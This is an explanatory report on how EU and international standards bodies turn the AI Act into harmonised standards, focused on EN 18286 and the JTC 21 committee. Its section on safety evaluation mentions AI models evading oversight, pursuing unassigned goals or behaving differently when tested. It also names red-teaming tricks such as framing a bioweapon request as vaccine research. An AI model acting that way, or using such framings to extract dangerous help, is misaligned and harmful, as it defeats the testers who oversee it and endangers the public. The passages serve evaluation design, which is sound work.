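# Technical standards bodies and mandatory requirements for AI safety evaluation

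## Standards bodies, legal requirements and AI safety evaluation

A standards body is an organisation, usually private, that publishes technical documents that committees of experts have agreed on. Manufacturers use these documents so that parts fit together and products from different firms behave alike. Legislators also use them. A statute can set a general safety goal, such as that a lift must not fall, and leave the brake, test load and safety margin to a standard. The European Union has written much of its product law this way since 1985, and in 2024 it extended the approach to artificial intelligence in the AI Act, its general law on AI. Some of the act's provisions require testing AI systems for risk, and the methods for doing this are much newer than those for testing lifts.

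### Who sets standards

The two main private international standards bodies are ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, which covers most subjects, and IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission, which covers electrical and electronic technology. Their members are national bodies, one for each country. Germany's member of ISO is DIN, and France's is AFNOR. Europe also has three recognised standards organisations. According to Eunews' *Technical standards for businesses* (2026), CEN covers most sectors, CENELEC covers the electrotechnical sector, and ETSI covers telecommunications and information technology.

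Companies and other organisations can take part in ETSI directly, whereas CEN and CENELEC work through national representation. An expert who wants to help write the European AI standards therefore applies through a national body for a place on JTC 21, the joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up for AI in June 2021. According to the European Commission's guidance on AI standards, the Vienna Agreement between CEN and ISO allows CEN to adopt an international standard in full as a European one. National bodies must withdraw any national standard that conflicts with a harmonised standard, which is a European standard that the Commission has requested in support of an EU law.

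NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is an agency of the US Department of Commerce, though it often appears in lists of standards bodies. Its staff write guidance, such as the 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, and take public comments on it, but no national delegations vote on the text. Congress or the president can set its tasks. NIST does not regulate companies, so its guidance binds them only if another authority or a contract requires them to follow it.

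*Standard*, a page from the Croatian national standards body HZN, defines a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. Consensus does not require unanimity. Under the joint ISO/IEC directives, substantial objections must be resolved, and the national bodies then vote. For the two organisations' joint committee on information technology, a guide from ISO/IEC (1994) set the approval threshold at 75% of the national bodies casting a vote. The need to settle objections can narrow standards on contested subjects. *Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022), an overview of the EU process for AI, notes that a working group may leave out very controversial material, and the finished standard may then cover less than the European Commission requested.

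Technical standards are voluntary in that a firm can choose whether to use them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), which governs European standardisation, defines a standard as a specification "with which compliance is not compulsory". But a firm that claims to conform to a standard must meet every requirement marked "shall". Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, explain that drafters use "shall" for a requirement, "should" for a recommendation, "may" for a permission and "can" for a possibility.

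### Management processes, test methods and performance levels

Standards differ in what they specify. A management standard describes how an organisation should run its work. The best-known example for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. It covers matters such as who is responsible for AI within a company, how the company assesses risks and how it reviews its own performance. A company can meet the standard without any of its models having achieved a particular test result. Meeting it also does not establish compliance with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission considers the standard's goals and definitions out of line with the quality management system that the Act requires, and has requested a new standard for that purpose.

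A test method describes how to measure something. ISO 6892-1, a standard for the tensile testing of metals, specifies how to pull a sample apart and record what happens, so that two laboratories testing the same metal should get nearly the same figures. It does not specify how strong the metal must be, because paper clips and bridge cables need different strengths.

A performance level provides that answer. Pouget and colleagues give an example from food safety. Experts may decide that the risk of lead poisoning from a certain food is acceptable if a laboratory test on a representative sample finds lead below a stated number of parts per million. Someone with no knowledge of toxicology can then apply the rule.

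Many documents combine a method with a level, and EU law allows standards bodies to set both. The 2012 regulation's definition of a technical specification includes levels of performance and safety as well as test methods. The AI field, however, lacks the knowledge to set numerical levels. Pouget and colleagues think it unlikely that the experts working on the AI Act's standards will arrive at thresholds like the one for lead, because the field is too diverse and does not have decades of experience with stable products. They expect standards that describe processes and rely on expert judgement to carry them out.

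### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

The most important route in the EU is the presumption of conformity. If a firm follows a harmonised standard whose reference the European Commission has published in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, authorities must presume that the firm meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. The Commission describes this as shifting the burden of proof to public authorities. A firm may use its own method instead, but it must then prove from scratch that the method is good enough. A small company facing a vague legal text may have little real choice but to follow the standard.

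Most European standards never acquire this status. ABC Color's *Bruselas quiere evitar que China domine el diseño de los estándares técnicos* (2026) reports that, of the 27,000 standards in force, the European organisations produced about 3,650 at the Commission's request.

A legislature can also make a standard compulsory by naming it in a statute or by giving an authority the power to do so. According to the preamble to the EU's 2012 regulation, the EU's 2002 telecommunications framework allowed the Commission to make the use of listed standards compulsory where interoperability between networks required it. A statute that names one edition of a standard keeps the law fixed as the technology changes, while a statute that names whatever edition is current lets a private committee change the law by revising its document.

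Licence and public contract conditions reach a narrower group, because they bind only firms that want the licence or contract. A regulator can limit a licence to operators that meet a named standard, and a public buyer can write the standard into its tender. Under EU procurement directives, public buyers are to describe what they want by reference to European standards where these exist, adding "or equivalent" so that suppliers can offer another solution.

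Courts can give weight to a standard without any action by the legislature. When an injured person sues a manufacturer for negligence, the court asks what a careful manufacturer would have done. A published standard is useful evidence of that, but it rarely settles the question. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held a tug company liable for not having working radios, although most tug companies didn't have them either. By the same logic, an industry cannot count on an undemanding standard it wrote for itself as a defence.

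### The New Approach of 1985

Until the mid-1980s the European Community tried to harmonise product rules by writing all the necessary technical and administrative requirements into detailed directives. The Commission's guide to product law, reproduced in part in SIQ's *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), calls this the "Old Approach". Article 100 of the EEC Treaty required every member state to agree to these directives, so one government protecting a domestic industry could delay the whole text, and negotiations on a single product could last for years. Paul Channon, a British trade minister, told Parliament in March 1985 that harmonisation had "proved disappointingly slow" (Hansard, 1985).

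Ministers changed course about six weeks later. The Council of the European Union's *Council Resolution of 7 May 1985 on a new approach* (1985) set out four principles:

1. Directives contain only the essential safety requirements, or other requirements in the general interest.
2. Standards organisations write the technical specifications, taking account of the current stage of technology.
3. Those specifications remain voluntary.
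4. National authorities must presume that products made in line with harmonised standards meet the essential requirements.

The new directives had the same treaty basis, so at first they still needed unanimity. But governments now had far less text to agree on, and one directive could cover a wide family of products. According to the resolution, the Commission intended this approach to halt the proliferation of "excessively technical separate Directives for each product".

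The Council's resolution kept public authorities responsible for deciding what was safe. It called for essential requirements precise enough to create enforceable obligations, so that a certification body could certify a product against the law alone where no standard existed. A member state could still take a dangerous product off the market even if it met every standard, and could cite a flaw in the standard as its reason. Under this plan, the law has to be workable without the standard, which only makes compliance easier to show. The AI Act makes this plan hard to follow where it requires providers of certain systems to reduce risk until it is "judged to be acceptable". Nobody can certify a system against that requirement without first deciding what risk is acceptable and to whom.

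In 2008 the EU consolidated two decades of such directives in a package called the New Legislative Framework. Its Decision 768/2008 supplied model provisions for later product laws, including a choice of procedures for conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the legal requirements. According to Bisconti and Galisai, these procedures range from internal control by the manufacturer to full quality assurance involving a third party.

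Regulation 1025/2012 then recognised CEN, CENELEC and ETSI as the European standardisation organisations and extended the rules to services. Older directives, on products from lifts to fireworks, each had their own procedure for objecting to a defective standard. The regulation replaced these with a single procedure and gave the European Parliament a right to object too.

The Commission proposed an overhaul of that regulation on 6 October 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* reports that the changes would cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four. They would also clarify when the Commission may use common specifications, which are technical requirements it adopts itself when suitable harmonised standards are missing. ABC Color reports that one of the Commission's reasons is that the EU still has no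 standards of its own in key technologies, including AI. Parliament and Council have not yet approved the proposal.

### What an AI safety evaluation is

An AI safety evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or can be made to do, used to judge its risk. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a language model could help an untrained person grow a dangerous virus. A capability test would give the model laboratory problems, such as why a cell culture keeps dying, and compare its answers with those of trained virologists. In adversarial testing, often called red teaming, specialists would try to trick the model into giving the same help, perhaps by presenting the request as vaccine research or splitting it into harmless-looking pieces. A test of safeguards would measure how many of a fixed set of harmful requests get past the developer's filters, and how many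 harmless requests the filters block by mistake.

The results can suggest different levels of risk. A model may contain a great deal of virology knowledge but have effective filters, in which case the risk depends on whether anyone can remove the filters or steal the model. A low score on the capability test may mean that the model lacks the knowledge, or only that the testers prompted it poorly.

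The virus example concerns catastrophic risk, the risk of very large-scale harm through, for example, biological weapons, major cyberattacks or the loss of human control over AI systems. Product regulators usually learn from accidents. After a few faulty heaters catch fire, the next edition of the standard is stricter. With catastrophic risks, even the first accident may be intolerable, so safety depends much more on tests before release.

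A law that says only "evaluate the system for safety" leaves nearly everything undecided. A complete evaluation duty has four parts, which the case of lead in food makes easy to see:

1. *Who must test.* The producer may run the test, or the law may insist on an independent laboratory.
2. *Which hazards the test covers.* A test for lead will not find bacteria.
3. *How the tester measures them.* This includes the choice of sample and instrument, and the treatment of measurement error.
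4. *What result is acceptable.* This is the acceptance criterion, here a number of parts per million, above which the food may not be sold.

A legislature can settle any of these itself and delegate the rest. In the virus example, it might require an outside evaluator and name biological weapons as a hazard, but leave the choice of laboratory problems to a standards committee. That would leave the fourth part, which is whether a model that matches a trained virologist may go on sale, and with what safeguards. More precise measurement does not settle that question, because it depends on how much risk the public should bear in exchange for the model's benefits.

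Bisconti and Galisai propose two layers of standards. General AI standards would fix families of tests and the form of the evidence, and sector standards would add the thresholds. They observe that a miss rate tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that supports medical diagnosis. A clinical standard could therefore require a minimum rate of correctly detected cases, while a railway standard could use the same family of tests with quite different limits. The proposal suits AI with a definite job in an established industry, where doctors or railway engineers already have some idea of how much error is tolerable. It is less useful for a general-purpose model, which has no single sector to provide an acceptance criterion.

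## How an EU legal requirement becomes a harmonised standard

Article 17 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to run a quality management system, a documented set of procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products. A provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. High-risk systems include those for hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. EN 18286:2026, which fills in the detail of Article 17, was the first standard supporting the Act to appear in the Official Journal, in October 2026, nearly three and a half years after the Commission first asked for it.

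### The request

Under Regulation 1025/2012, the Commission starts the process by drafting a standardisation request. It consults the standards organisations and the EU-funded groups for consumers, workers, small firms and the environment, then submits the draft to a committee of member state representatives. If the committee gives a negative opinion, the Commission can't adopt the request as it stands. Once the request is adopted, the standards organisations have a month to accept or refuse it. The Commission can't order them to write a standard, so if they refuse, it has to find an alternative.

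The Commission sent CEN and CENELEC its first request for AI standards on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law. The experts could start early, but they had to work from a bill that Parliament and the Council were still changing. In September 2024 the two organisations reported significant delays. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) repealed the first request and replaced it with one based on the final Act. CEN and CENELEC could have refused either request.

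The new request covers ten subjects for high-risk systems, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, cybersecurity and quality management. The Act also requires the Commission to request standards for general-purpose models where applicable, but this request does not cover them. The deadline was 31 August 2025, ten weeks after the decision, and CEN and CENELEC had published none of the standards by then.

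The request also requires standards to include testing procedures and "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable, and to take account of the state of the art. The European Commission defines the state of the art as what the field accepts as good practice based on consolidated findings, and says it need not include research at an experimental stage. This definition favours established test methods over new ones, even where the new ones address a more serious risk.

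### Drafting

JTC 21 writes the text in working groups of experts, and the Commission attends without a vote. Seven Commission officials follow the committee as observers and counsellors, five of them from the AI Office unit responsible for regulation and compliance. According to the Commission's reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, these officials explain the law to the experts and try to catch problems that would later prevent citation. The Commission says it has no power to interfere with the technical content as long as the standard follows the required procedure and matches the legislation.

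In practice the Commission has a good deal of influence over the standards, whoever drafts them. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the AI drafts against the checklist that the Commission uses for finished standards. They found problems with the drafts' level of detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together. Experts who know that the Commission may refuse to cite a vague standard have a strong reason to make it more specific.

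Outsiders see little of this because CEN and CENELEC keep working documents inside the committees. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to address the lack of openness.

A draft can stall at this stage if the experts disagree. The Commission can press them to work faster, and did, but it cannot finish the text for them.

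### Public enquiry and formal vote

Once the committee considers a draft ready, CEN sends it to its members, the national standards bodies of 34 countries, for public enquiry. Each body gathers comments in its country and votes. The enquiry is the first chance for most people outside the committee to read the text and object to it. If the vote is negative, the draft goes back to the committee. The enquiry on the quality management draft, numbered prEN 18286, opened on 30 October 2025, according to a copy of the Commission's standardisation page on Longterm Wiki.

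In the normal procedure, the committee then revises the draft in response to the comments, and CEN puts the final text to a formal vote. The national bodies can accept or reject the text but no longer change it. CEN-CENELEC (2021) told experts on electrotechnical standards that once this vote has begun, only the annexes linking a standard to EU law can still be changed.

CEN and CENELEC give larger countries' votes more weight, and a draft needs a qualified majority to pass. For decades the threshold was 71% of the weighted votes cast, excluding abstentions. Under such a rule, a few large countries voting together can block a standard, but one country alone cannot.

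### The October 2025 shortcuts

By autumn 2025 the standards were late, and the Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. On 14–16 October the Technical Boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee the committees, agreed on what they called exceptional measures. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, the aim was to have the key standards available by the last quarter of 2026. The boards asked JTC 21 to form a small drafting group of experts already active in the committee to finish the six most delayed drafts. They also allowed a draft to skip the formal vote if its enquiry was positive.

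The objection to these measures is that they weaken consensus, which gives standards bodies much of their authority. Working groups normally write the text themselves, but for the six delayed drafts they would receive the small group's version "for information and final comments". Skipping the second vote may matter more. A national body can approve a draft at enquiry and attach a list of faults, expecting to vote again once the committee has dealt with them. Without that vote, the comments are held over until the next edition. Meanwhile, the Commission may cite the uncorrected edition, and firms can rely on it.

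CEN and CENELEC replied that the enquiry remains open to every national member and stakeholder, and that the boards had consulted the EU-funded stakeholder organisations before deciding. They described the measures as temporary and promised that JTC 21 would start on the next version of each standard immediately after publication. Their reply addresses openness better than consensus, because an open enquiry lets people raise objections but does not resolve them before publication. Still, CEN and CENELEC had no perfect option, since without standards providers would have had to interpret the Act by themselves.

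EN 18286 seems to have had its formal approval vote anyway. A catalogue entry for the standard, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), shows that the vote closed on 11 June 2026. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates the standard's adoption to 12 July.

### Assessment, citation and objection

At that point EN 18286 was an ordinary European standard, and following it created no presumption of conformity. The Commission still had to assess whether the standard met the terms of the request and satisfied the legal requirements it was meant to cover. The Commission often relies on outside consultants for this work under other product laws, but for AI it chose to use AI Office staff, supported by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service.

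The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, or cite only part of it. If it is satisfied, it adopts a decision and publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal. For EN 18286 this was Implementing Decision 2026/2274. Digital Policy Alert gives 14 October 2026 as the date from which EN 18286 applied as a cited standard, and Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced the citation on 19 October. This was only three months after the standard's adoption, but the Commission had followed the drafting for years and probably found little in the text that it did not expect.

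A member state or the European Parliament can still formally object if it believes the standard does not fully meet the requirements. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference, which means it rules on objections to standards it has approved. Companies, charities and people harmed by an AI system cannot start this procedure, so they have to persuade a government or Parliament to do it.

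### What EN 18286 covers

The Commission's request requires each harmonised standard to contain an annex that matches its clauses to the law and states any gaps. In EN 18286 this is Annex ZA. The legal provision that the standard supports is Article 17, and the clause headings of the October 2025 enquiry draft follow that article closely:

| Subject in Article 17 | Clause of the draft |
|---|---|
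| Strategy for complying with the Act | 4.4 |
| Choice of standards and other technical solutions | 4.4.3 |
| Documents and records | 4.5 |
| Responsibilities of managers and staff | 5.3 |
| Resources and supply | 7.1 and 9.2 |
| Communication | 7.3 |
| Risk management | 8.1 |
| Design and development | 8.3 |
| Testing and validation | 8.4 |
| Data management | 8.5 |
| Monitoring after sale | 9.4 |
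| Reporting of serious incidents | 9.5 |

The Act's essential requirements for the AI system itself, such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight, are set out separately in Articles 8 to 15. The draft standard, EN 18286, requires a provider to have a strategy for meeting them, and JTC 21 is writing other standards on how to do so. A provider could therefore comply fully with EN 18286 and still sell a system that is too inaccurate to be legal.

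The draft defines verification as confirming, through objective evidence, that a system meets specified requirements, and it allows test results as evidence. The provider is also expected to set measurable quality objectives. These provisions mainly settle the first of the four parts of an evaluation duty, because the provider has to ensure that testing happens.

The citation may not create a presumption of conformity with Article 17. The European Union's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* grants the presumption for the requirements in Section 2 of the chapter on high-risk systems, but Article 17 is in Section 3. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* nonetheless presents the standard as a clearer route to demonstrating conformity with Article 17. adamleonsmith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* says more cautiously that the standard would "hopefully"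 confer the presumption for that article.

Article 40 now mentions a presumption for both sections, but in a paragraph with a narrower purpose: it requires the Commission to request standards that help firms comply with the AI Act and other product laws together. A provider that follows EN 18286 has strong evidence in its favour because the Commission has accepted the standard. It is unclear whether a court would treat this as a full legal presumption for Article 17.

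### Why ISO/IEC 42001 did not qualify

The 2025 request permits the use of international standards only where they are compatible with the Act's definitions, objectives and obligations. The Commission had already concluded that ISO/IEC 42001, available since December 2023, was not compatible, although adopting it as a European standard could have saved CEN two years of work. According to adamleonsmith, the AI Office indicated as early as May 2024 that the standard was not fully aligned with the Act.

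The European Commission gave the Ombudsman two reasons: ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act define risk differently, and their management systems have different overall objectives. ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, a definition ISO uses across its management standards. The effect can be good or bad, and the organisation considers it in relation to its own aims. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm.

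If a company's recruitment software wrongly rejects older applicants, its managers could use the ISO definition to record the problem as a risk of losing customers, and weigh it against the profit from selling the software quickly. Under the Act, the relevant harm is to the applicants, and the company's commercial aims do not reduce it. ISO/IEC 42001 does call for organisations to assess effects on individuals and society, but it lets each organisation decide what to do about those effects in light of its own policy, which is not a sufficient basis for a law that protects third parties.

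JTC 21 adapted the definition of quality to the Act's approach in its draft of EN 18286. ISO's general vocabulary defines quality as the degree to which something fulfils requirements, including customer expectations. The draft removes the words "degree of" and defines quality as fulfilling regulatory requirements. A product that satisfies its customers but breaches the AI Act therefore has no quality in this sense. Firms that already use ISO/IEC 42001 do not need to start again, because an annex matches the draft's clauses to the corresponding clauses of that standard.

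### What changes for a provider

Suppose a market surveillance authority, the public body that checks products already on sale, doubts whether the recruitment company tested its software properly. If the company followed a cited standard for this testing, the authority has to show that the company applied it badly or that the standard falls short of the law. If the company used its own method instead, it has to justify that method, although the underlying legal requirement is the same.

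A standard can also affect who carries out the conformity assessment. The rules are in Article 43 of the Act, and they differ by type of system:

- *Biometric systems*, such as those that identify people by their faces. A provider that has applied harmonised standards or common specifications for the essential requirements may choose between assessing the system itself and using a notified body, an independent organisation that a state has authorised for the task. If it has not applied them, has applied only part of them, or no such documents exist, it must use a notified body.
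- *Other sensitive uses on the Act's list*, such as hiring, education and credit scoring. The provider assesses its own system, whether or not it follows a standard.
- *Products that already have their own EU safety law*, such as lifts and medical devices. The procedure in that law applies. Some of these laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment if it follows harmonised standards for the product. It can use that option only if it also follows harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's essential requirements.

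The standard therefore affects the procedure most in biometrics and some regulated products. For the recruitment company, it changes only the burden of proof. EN 18286 alone does not allow a biometric provider to self-assess, because it does not supply the technical means of meeting the essential requirements. Self-assessment will have to wait until the other JTC 21 standards are cited.

Some manufacturers argued that a product should not count as high-risk if it is made to harmonised standards and checked by its own manufacturer, a procedure called internal control. The Commission rejected this argument in draft guidelines of May 2026. According to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*, choosing internal control cannot remove a product's high-risk classification.

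Draft EN 18286 lists four ways to demonstrate compliance with the essential requirements: cited harmonised standards, common specifications, other standards, and other technical solutions. Its example of the last is a company that makes fall detectors and develops its own solution after studying the risks in depth. The company must then describe that solution in its technical documentation.

Under Article 82, if a system complies with the Act but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the authorities can require the provider to remove the danger.

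### Common specifications as a fallback

The Commission has a way around a standards body that refuses, delays or does poor work. Under Article 41 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, it can write common specifications itself and adopt them as an implementing act, subject to a vote by member state representatives. It must first have requested a harmonised standard, and one of the following must have happened:

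1. No European standards organisation accepted the request.
2. The standards did not arrive by the deadline.
3. The standards do not deal adequately with fundamental rights.
4. The standards do not comply with the request.

There must also be no cited harmonised standard covering the same requirements, and no prospect of one within a reasonable period. The last condition leaves the Commission considerable discretion. CEN and CENELEC missed the August 2025 deadline, which satisfied the second ground, but as long as they were promising standards for late 2026, the Commission could reasonably hold that citation was still to be expected.

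Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard, but a provider that departs from common specifications must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. The Commission must repeal them, wholly or in part, once it cites a harmonised standard on the same requirements. Article 41 covers the essential requirements and the duties for general-purpose models but not Article 17, so the Commission could not have used it to replace EN 18286.

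In February 2026 the European Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning any common specifications "at this stage". It valued the standards process for bringing together the views of industry and society, and said it could issue guidance to fill the gaps left by the delay. It would reconsider if CEN and CENELEC delivered standards that failed its assessment. The Commission also has a practical reason for reluctance, since it would need to find the same scarce experts and settle the same disputes, and would then bear sole responsibility for the result.

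The EU legislature postponed the deadlines. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives the late standards as one reason compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the new deadlines are 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses on the Act's list and 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. These duties had been due in August 2026 and August 2027, respectively.

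Postponement spares firms from complying without standards, but it also means a private committee's delay has kept a public law from taking effect. Common specifications are meant to prevent this, but the Commission had not used them for the AI Act. The pending revision of Regulation 1025/2012 would clarify when it may use them. The current standardisation request expires on 28 February 2027. If any of the AI standards are unfinished by then, the Commission will probably have to extend the request or issue a third one.

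## Who writes the standards and what they know

Pouget and colleagues explain that experts usually join JTC 21 through their national standards bodies, which typically charge a fee for a place on their AI committees. These committees can appoint their members to JTC 21's working groups. CEN and CENELEC don't pay these experts or cover their travel, so an employer often does. The experts' code of conduct requires them to work for the benefit of Europe as a whole, even if their employer would prefer something else.

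JTC 21 has five working groups, one of which coordinates the committee's work. The others cover operational matters such as risk and quality management, engineering matters such as datasets and bias, trustworthiness (which includes human oversight and accuracy), and cybersecurity. Working group members speak for themselves and their employers, but only the national delegations vote.

This arrangement favours organisations with staff to spare. *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reports that a company with branches in several countries can join the national body in each. One expert from a non-profit told the group that it took nine months just to get access to the documents.

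### Consumers, workers, the environment and small firms

Regulation 1025/2012 gives four stakeholder organisations a separate place in the process. They can take part without going through a national body, and the EU helps to fund them. The European Commission gives the following average annual grants, which cover all of their standards work and not only AI:

| Organisation | Represents | EU funding per year | Role in JTC 21 |
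|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small firms | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on operational matters |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group; co-chairs the task group on inclusiveness |
| Environmental Coalition on Standards (ECOS) | The environment | €833,000 | Mainly monitors the work |
| European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) | Workers | €366,000 | Chairs the task group on inclusiveness |

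SBS holds the most important of these posts. Its working group writes the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and a working group's leader, the convenor, decides when the group has reached consensus. Some individual experts also receive EU money through the StandICT.eu programme, whose *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management (CEN/CENELEC JTC21)* lists one of the programme's funded fellows as convenor for the risk management standard.

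None of the four organisations has a vote, so they also need allies in the national committees. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that ANEC used a foundation grant to set up a task force of nine consumer professionals from eight countries and prepare them to join these committees.

### Two counts of the same committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory compiled its own in late 2024, mostly by searching LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee. It found 143 people, of whom 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies (55% combined). Another 23 came from universities and think tanks (16%) and 13 from civil society (9%).

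JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness sent members a questionnaire in March 2025. According to the European Commission, the results show that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the committee's experts. A year earlier, the Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) had acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants", though the Commission had no official figures at the time.

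| | Corporate Europe Observatory | Questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Who was counted | People whom the group found online | Members who replied |
| Number of people | 143 | The Commission gives no number |
| Response rate | Does not apply | The Commission gives no rate |
| Basis for sorting | Employer | Interest represented |
| Consultants | A separate group, added to companies | The Commission does not explain |

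The treatment of consultants could explain the whole difference. In Corporate Europe Observatory's sample, 65 people, or 45%, worked for neither a company nor a consultancy. If all 65 had counted as non-industry and seven of the 24 consultants had called themselves independent, the non-industry share would have passed half. A self-employed consultant could reasonably tick "independent" on a form even if most of her income came from one software company. Consultants do not have to say publicly whom they are paid to represent.

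Both counts also missed people. The Commission said in January 2025 that there were more than 200 registered experts, while ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives a figure of more than 300. Consultants who sell advice on the AI Act have a commercial reason to advertise their seat that civil servants lack, so the count based on online mentions may overrepresent them, though Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias in who mentions the committee online. The questionnaire, which was open for about two and a half weeks, may be biased in the other direction, because people who care about diversity on the committee were probably more likely to answer a survey on that subject.

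The detailed results are on an internal platform that requires a login. In September 2025 ETUC promised a summary in the next edition of its newsletter, but the November edition did not include one, and the December edition listed the questionnaire's topics without any figures. On the available evidence, companies are probably the largest single group, and whether industry has a majority depends on how one classifies the consultants.

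JTC 21's chair, for example, is hard to classify. *Harmonised standards for the AI Act in the European and OECD context* (Hallensleben, 2025) lists him as chief trust officer of Resaro, a company that tests AI systems. He works in industry, but a testing company has different interests from a developer, since strict testing requirements bring the testing company business.

It is also hard to tell from headcounts who votes and who writes the standards. The balance is clearer in the national committees that publish their membership. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry made up more than half of the French, British and Dutch AI committees, while civil society had 4% of the French seats and two of the 89 British ones. An anonymous officer of one national committee said that about twenty people there follow the work and at most five write the standards. Another anonymous expert recalled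 hearing people from seven countries voice similar opinions in a meeting and later learning that they all had the same line manager. These are individual anecdotes, but a former employee of BEUC, the European consumer organisation, also described experts from different countries who worked for one company and defended each other's comments.

### Should companies write the tests they must pass?

The Commission defends industry's presence mainly by arguing that companies have the necessary knowledge. Turning a legal requirement into a specification takes people who have built AI systems and know how they fail. Companies are also the main users of the standards, and they can tell a committee when a proposed test is impossible to run. The Commission rejected a suggestion to apply its own expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules to JTC 21, because those rules would exclude experts from every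 company that provides AI systems.

The argument against letting companies help write the standards is that they have an interest in tests they already pass. Tobacco companies, for example, helped write the methods for testing cigarettes. This can cause a problem even when companies act in good faith. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, told Corporate Europe Observatory that drafting often begins with an empty page and a call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can submit it, and the discussion then starts from that policy. The company has less to change if the final standard stays close to what it submitted.

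The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 is the best-documented test of how much power companies have in JTC 21. According to an expert who sits on both JTC 21 and SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, large US technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to use the standard to meet the AI Act's quality management requirement. A Microsoft employee had edited the standard in SC 42 and was also JTC 21's editor for quality management. Other experts objected that the standard did not fit the Act. JTC 21 eventually went through it line by line, kept what was compatible and wrote the rest itself. The dispute delayed work on the quality management standard by more than a year. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large companies wanted such delays, but they offered no proof.

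Companies also have different interests. More than half of the company representatives in the sample worked for European firms, most of which had only one representative, and nearly a quarter worked for US firms. A medical device maker that buys its AI from a large US supplier, for example, may want strict requirements for that supplier.

Some academics propose a "twin track" that would keep the experts but have the Commission preside over the drafting of standards that support digital laws, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. They think the existing process works well for making products compatible and for basic health and safety. Under their proposal, the Commission would control the agenda but would still have to find people who understand the technology. ETUC's December newsletter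 reports that in November 2025 Commission officials told JTC 21 that the standards were late largely because of a shortage of technical expertise.

### Who knows how to test for catastrophic risk?

Tests for catastrophic risk need skills that few experts in software quality or product safety have. Four matter most:

- *Biosecurity.* Someone has to know which steps in making a dangerous virus actually stop amateurs. A model that explains textbook virology well may give no help with those steps, and a test that covers only the textbook would overstate the danger.
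- *Offensive cybersecurity.* People who break into computer systems for a living can build a realistic practice network and judge whether an attack on it would work against a defended target.
- *Elicitation.* This means getting a model to perform as well as it can, with good prompts, extra tools, more computing time or further training. If testers do it badly, a dangerous model looks safe.
- *Loss of control.* Testers look for signs that a model evades oversight or works towards goals that nobody gave it. They also have to consider that it may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested.

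Most people with these skills work for leading AI companies, government bodies or specialist evaluators. The companies have full access to their models, including versions without safety training. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute can combine model testing with intelligence about real threats. Specialist evaluators include METR, a US non-profit that measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception.

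The membership records don't show how many of these people sit on JTC 21. Even the internal platform shows only which national body appointed an expert. The two counts from 2025 don't answer the question either, because Corporate Europe Observatory sorted people by employer, and the questionnaire covered experience with standards and familiarity with the AI Act, health, safety and fundamental rights. Corporate Europe Observatory found four current Microsoft employees, two from Amazon and at least one from Google. It named nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic, but its list was incomplete. In any case, a large company may send a standards specialist who has never tested a model for dangerous capabilities.

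There is even less data on who participates in SC 42. Corporate Europe Observatory found no figures on participation in ISO and IEC more recent than a 2004 study of ISO standards, in which companies and consultants made up half of the participants. It did find that a vice president of Huawei's research arm chairs SC 42 and that employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA lead some of its working groups. SC 42 is relevant because its work includes a document on red teaming, which depends heavily on skill in elicitation.

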